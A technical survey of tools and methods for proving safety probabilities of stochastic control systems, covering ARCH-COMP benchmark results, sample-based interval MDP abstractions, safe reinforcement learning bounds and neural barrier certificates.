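In the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, Abate, Blom and colleagues (2019) compared FAUST² and StocHy on a model of automated anaesthesia in which three variables had to stay within limits for ten steps. FAUST² ran for five hours and produced an error of 1. StocHy's IMDP engine took 86 seconds and proved a safety probability of at least 0.994, with an error of 0.02.

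The tasks differed slightly. The IMDP run used a single value for the controller's input, on the grounds that the input hardly mattered over ten steps, while StocHy's own FAUST²-style engine selected from three. The problem was also fairly easy. Because the noise was small, another method cut off the noise's extreme values and proved a probability of 0.999 in 0.28 seconds without dividing the state space.

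Newer tools soon outpaced StocHy. AMYTISS, which first appeared in the competition results in 2020, builds an ordinary MDP but spreads the work over many processors, including graphics cards. It can also recompute transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them all. SySCoRe, which followed in 2021, replaces the model with one that has fewer variables, divides that model's state space into cells, and bounds the error from both steps. Its error doesn't grow in proportion to the horizon, so it too can handle unlimited horizons.

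The SySCoRe result in the table comes from *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2022), and the other results come from *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2021).

| Problem | StocHy | AMYTISS | SySCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, 3 variables | 0.40 s; at least 0.99, error 0.02 | 0.29 s; about 0.99 | – |
| Building, 4 variables | 7.2 s; at least 0.99, error 0.05 | 0.92 s; about 0.99 | – |
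| Building, 7 variables | 336 s; at least 0.8, error 0.23 | 12.5 s; about 0.8 | 83 s; at least 0.90 |
| Integrator chain, 2 variables | 4.8 s | 8.7 s | – |
| Integrator chain, 3 variables | 3,226 s | 67 s | – |

The times are only a rough guide. The tables in the 2021 report list a common processor for most of them, but according to its text, the developers used their own machines. AMYTISS was faster but gave a weaker result, because its probabilities come without an error figure. On the seven-variable building, SySCoRe was faster than StocHy and proved a higher probability, after reducing the model to two variables.

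The competition tests scaling with the integrator chain, in which each variable feeds into the next. Going from two variables to three multiplied StocHy's running time by more than 600 and AMYTISS's by about eight. This result reflects much less well on StocHy than the 12-variable case study does. AMYTISS also solved a seven-variable car-parking problem in about 14 minutes by recomputing probabilities on demand, since the full MDP would not have fitted in memory.

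FAUST² last produced a new benchmark result in 2020 and did not take part in 2021, the last year StocHy participated. In 2022, Abate and colleagues explained that FAUST², StocHy and AMYTISS were absent because they did not natively support stochastic hybrid systems, the main type of model in that edition. This explanation is odd for StocHy, although several of the 2022 problems were in continuous time, which it cannot handle.

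The category had no competition in 2024. When it returned, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) still listed both Oxford tools as established but recorded no new benchmark for either. Two of the three newcomers use IMDPs, the same kind of finite model as StocHy. *IMPaCT* (2024) introduced the first, IMPaCT, short for "Interval MDP Parallel Construction for Controller Synthesis". It builds IMDPs in parallel on ordinary processors and graphics cards. For unlimited horizons, it uses a form of the recursion that is guaranteed to converge to an optimal controller. The second, IntervalMDP.jl, is written in Julia and uses a model's structure to save memory and tighten the bounds. The third newcomer, PRoTECT, searches for certificates, which are functions of the state that prove a safety bound without a grid.

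Having many variables remains a problem for tools that use a grid. Abate and colleagues therefore added smaller versions of three existing problems in 2025, so that more tools could be used on them. The smaller car model has three variables instead of seven, the patrol robot has two instead of four, and the building has one instead of seven.

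## Getting guarantees when the system is learned from data

FAUST² and StocHy both need the transition kernel as a formula, which nobody has for a drone in gusty wind or a robot on worn wheels. Accurate models are often unavailable or too complex to use (*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, 2026), but engineers usually have flight logs or a simulator. One Oxford method estimates the transition probabilities from such data and stores them in an IMDP. Another trains a neural network as a certificate instead of building a finite model.

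### From noise samples to probability intervals

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, keep a linear model with known matrices and give up only the noise distribution:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + q_k + w_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the control input, $q_k$ a known disturbance and $w_k$ the noise. The noise can have a distribution of any shape, as long as the distribution stays the same over time and the noise is independent from step to step. The user supplies $N$ noise samples, either from a simulator or by subtracting the predicted motion from recorded runs.

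The abstraction uses a similar grid but defines its actions differently. Each action has a target point, normally the centre of a cell, and the controller picks the input that would take the system exactly there without noise. An action is available in a cell only if, from every point in the cell, some permitted input can do this. The next state is then the target point plus the noise, wherever in the cell the system started. This removes the error that FAUST² bounds with Lipschitz constants and StocHy with minima and maxima. But the inputs have to be strong enough to steer every variable. For a drone with one motor command but two variables, position and velocity, the controller has to plan two steps at a time.

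Only the noise is left to estimate. To find the chance of landing in a given cell, the method adds the target point to every sample and counts how many of the results fall inside. With 800 hits out of 3,200, the obvious estimate is 0.25, but another 3,200 samples would give a slightly different number. The method therefore calculates a lower limit $\check p$ and an upper limit $\hat p$. If $n$ samples miss the cell, the lower limit solves

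$$\frac{\beta}{2N} = \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{N}{i}(1-\check p)^i\,\check p^{\,N-i}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that at most $n$ samples would miss if the true chance of a hit were $\check p$. If the true chance were at the lower limit, at least this many hits would occur with probability $\beta/2N$. A symmetric equation gives the upper limit, and the true chance lies between these limits with confidence at least $1-\beta$. With the $\beta$ used in the satellite test below, 800 hits in 3,200 samples give an interval from about 0.20 to 0.31 (author's calculation).

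These intervals become the bounds on the transition probabilities of an IMDP, and the same recursion that StocHy uses produces a policy and a lower bound on its success probability. But an IMDP can contain millions of intervals, and a single wrong one could invalidate that lower bound. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most $\beta$ times the number of distinct intervals, so $\beta$ has to be tiny.

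This argument has a gap because Badings and colleagues assume that a cell is unreachable if no sample lands in it. With 3,200 samples and the satellite's $\beta$, under their own formula, the probability of reaching such a cell could be as high as 0.0085 (author's calculation). If the noise can take any value, an unsafe cell that the samples missed is treated as impossible to reach. Using more samples reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

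### A docking satellite and two different numbers

In the satellite test, a spacecraft must dock with another within 16 time steps while avoiding a third one between them. The model has six variables and a grid of 158,125 cells. A full IMDP on this grid has about 339 million transitions, but the chance of landing in a cell depends only on the cell's position relative to the target point, which leaves about 6.4 million distinct intervals. For an overall confidence of 95%, the probability that each interval is wrong must be at most $7.86 \times 10^{-9}$.

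With 3,200 noise samples, the guaranteed probability of docking safely was 56%, while the same controller succeeded in 74% of simulations. Both figures are low partly because the noise was deliberately strong. Most of the gap probably comes from the width of the intervals, since the actions are chosen so that the position within a cell adds no error.

The 0.56 is a lower bound on the probability that the satellite's docking attempt succeeds under the computed policy. The 95% is the confidence in that bound, which depends on the sampled data. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, at most one in twenty of the resulting bounds would be wrong. More docking attempts don't reduce this risk, because once the samples are drawn, the bound is either right or wrong for every attempt. FAUST² and StocHy need no confidence figure, since they take the kernel as given.

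Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.995% would widen the interval [0.20, 0.31] by only about an eighth, whereas halving its width would take about four times as many samples (author's calculation).

In a drone test from the same paper, with 25,515 cells and 64 time steps, $\beta$ was 0.01 for each interval. Multiplying that by tens of thousands of intervals gives far more than 1, so the theorem gives no overall confidence for the drone. The simulations are better evidence. Over 10,000 runs at each sample size, the drone did at least as well as the IMDP bound, but clearly worse than an ordinary MDP built from the raw estimates predicted.

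In a test on a heated room, the sampling method, which works without the noise distribution, guaranteed probabilities similar to StocHy's. They were slightly higher near the goal temperature and slightly lower near the edges of the range. The sampling method took between 3 and 9 seconds, while StocHy took 45 minutes.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

The 2023 method still requires the drone's mass and friction to be known exactly. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, drop this requirement. Their tool, which Abate co-developed, needs only a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the dynamics:

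$$|f(x_1,u,\eta) - f(x_2,u,\eta)| \le L\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

Here $f$ gives the next state and $\eta$ is the random disturbance. If a sampled transition starts at the centre of a cell, the same disturbance would take any other point in the cell, at distance $d$ from the centre, to within $Ld$ of the sampled landing point. Each sample therefore represents a small region of possible landing points. A region wholly inside a target cell counts towards both the lower and upper limits on the probability of that transition, while one that only partly overlaps the cell counts towards the upper limit only.

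This can make the IMDP very conservative. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the enlarged regions may touch cells that no sample reached, which adds transitions with a lower bound of zero. DARSY reduces this conservatism by also bounding the total probability of landing in a block of cells, which rules out some combinations of transition probabilities that a plain IMDP would allow.

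*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) had already combined noisy observations with a Lipschitz constant $L$ to learn an IMDP. DARSY is, to its developers' knowledge, the first general-purpose tool for this task. Both need $L$. A finite set of observations cannot establish it, because the dynamics could be steeper between the sampled points. It has to come from expert knowledge, a worst-case calculation, or an estimate that adds further smoothness assumptions.

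Learning from data doesn't reduce the number of cells either. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), which Abate co-authored, addresses this by replacing one large table with a model made of smaller parts, estimated from separate transition counts.

### A policy that keeps changing

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error. Samples from one policy say nothing directly about the next, so every update undermines the guarantee. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a base policy that is already fairly safe. They run it many times, count the violations, and use a binomial formula like the one above to obtain an upper bound $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ on the probability of a violation. They then limit how far the new policy can move. In every state, it may make no action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as under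 the base policy. For an episode of $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{violation under the new policy}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T$$

The probability of any trajectory is a product that includes one policy factor per step. Each policy factor grows by at most $\alpha$, and the environment factors stay the same, so they can remain unknown. The proof uses the forward-in-time recursion that Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate had developed for their error bounds.

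The test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without first entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a bound of 0.009, with a one in ten million chance of being wrong. At $\alpha = 1.12$ the bound rose to 0.1, and the average successful run shortened from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At $\alpha \approx 1.25$ the bound reached 1 and became useless.

The policy was still behaving well at that point. A separate bound, calculated from 1,000 test runs at each setting, stayed near 0.025, which is a conservative figure. It was still 0.025 at $\alpha = 100$ for a policy trained within the limit, but a policy trained without regard for the hazard and restricted only afterwards became much more dangerous at that setting.

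The guarantee therefore stops being useful long before the system stops being safe, and longer episodes make this worse. Over 100 steps, even $\alpha = 1.05$ would multiply the bound by more than 130 (author's calculation). The FAUST² bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

### Certificates instead of cells

Certificates come from barrier functions in control theory and from supermartingales, which are random processes that never rise on average. They do not use a grid and did not develop from the gridding methods behind FAUST², but they address the same question and also give a proven bound on a probability.

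Let $A$ now be the set of unsafe states. A certificate is a function $V$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$V(s) \ge 1 \ \text{ for } s \in A, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s] \le V(s) \ \text{ for } s \notin A$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The probability of ever reaching $A$ from $s$ is then at most $V(s)$. One can read $V$ as a risk score that doesn't rise on average. If it starts at 0.05 and has to be at least 1 on entering the unsafe set, the system can enter with probability at most 5%. No time limit is needed.

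The exact probability of reaching $A$ is the smallest function that meets these conditions, and a certificate is any other function that meets them. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) shows that barrier functions and finite abstractions both approximate the same dynamic programming problem. Finite abstractions can get as close to the best possible bound as computing time allows. Barrier functions don't guarantee this, but they take less computation.

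Neustroev (2026) explains in *The Treachery of Certificates* that neural networks suit the search for certificates because a certificate is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. The network proposes a function, and a solver looks for a state at which a condition fails. If the solver finds one, that state is added to the training data and training resumes. If no such state exists, the certificate is valid, even if the training was haphazard. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), the Oxford group's tool for this method, can search for a controller at the same time as the certificate. It leaves stochastic models to future work, so it proves properties outright and gives no probabilities.

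*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) applies the loop to random systems. Training penalises the network for breaking either condition at the sampled states, and for a high value at the starting state, since that value is the bound. In one test, a robot moves along a road beside a cliff and sometimes drifts towards the edge. The best linear certificate gives an upper bound of 0.455 on the chance of a fall. A network with four neurons lowered the bound to 0.055 on average and succeeded in nine attempts out of ten. It took about two and a half minutes, while the linear method took a tenth of a second. Four of the 17 test programs had no linear certificate, but on the seven simplest the linear bounds were slightly better.

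A valid certificate can still be extremely loose. In another test, a robot starts at position 10 and in each step moves back by 2 or forward by 1 with equal probability, until it passes below 0. The neural certificate gives a bound of about 0.027 on the probability that the robot ever gets beyond 100. The function $1.618^{\,x-100}$, whose base is the golden ratio, also meets both conditions and gives a bound below $2 \times 10^{-19}$ (author's calculation). The neural bound is looser because a few neurons with straight-line pieces cannot match such a steep curve.

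Abate and colleagues call their approach data-driven, but only the network's training can rely on sampled transitions alone. The solver needs a formula for the average of $V$ after one step, and therefore the kernel. *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers* goes further, with a method that learns barrier certificates directly from recorded trajectories of black-box systems. *LUCID*, by Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, including Sadegh Soudjani of FAUST², also addresses systems with black-box AI components.

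Other recent work certifies different properties or finds certificates in different ways. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026), by Cui, Zhao, Abate and colleagues, uses barrier certificates to bound what an outside observer can infer from a system's outputs. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it. Like Fossil, it deals mainly with systems that have no randomness, and its benchmark has 105 problems.

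### Systems with a memory

The recursion and the certificate conditions both assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one. Learned models can easily violate this assumption, because the recorded variables may omit something relevant. In an invented example, a ventilation fan always fails on the tenth step after a service, and the state contains only CO₂ and temperature. In the pooled data, one transition in ten leaves the safe set. The recursion then gives a 35% chance of staying safe for the ten steps after a service, while the true chance is zero. More data would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Adding the time since the last service to the state would fix the model, but someone would have to know that it matters.

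Licio Romao, a co-author of the 2023 sampling method, addressed this problem with Oliver Schön and Soudjani in *Safety Certification is Classification* (2026). According to PulseAugur's *AI safety certification reframed as classification, bypassing recursive errors*, the paper treats certification as a classification problem, an approach that avoids the errors of a step-by-step recursion and extends to non-Markovian systems.

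A system may also change after certification. *VeRecycle* (2025) looks for the parts of the old guarantee that still hold after a change, for example when someone spills water on the floor where a robot operates.

Abate also co-wrote a much broader proposal with 16 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI systems should have to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of other safety-critical systems do. The main objection is that a proof applies only to the model, and a model for an AI system that acts among people would have to cover far more than a satellite's motion or the air in a room.
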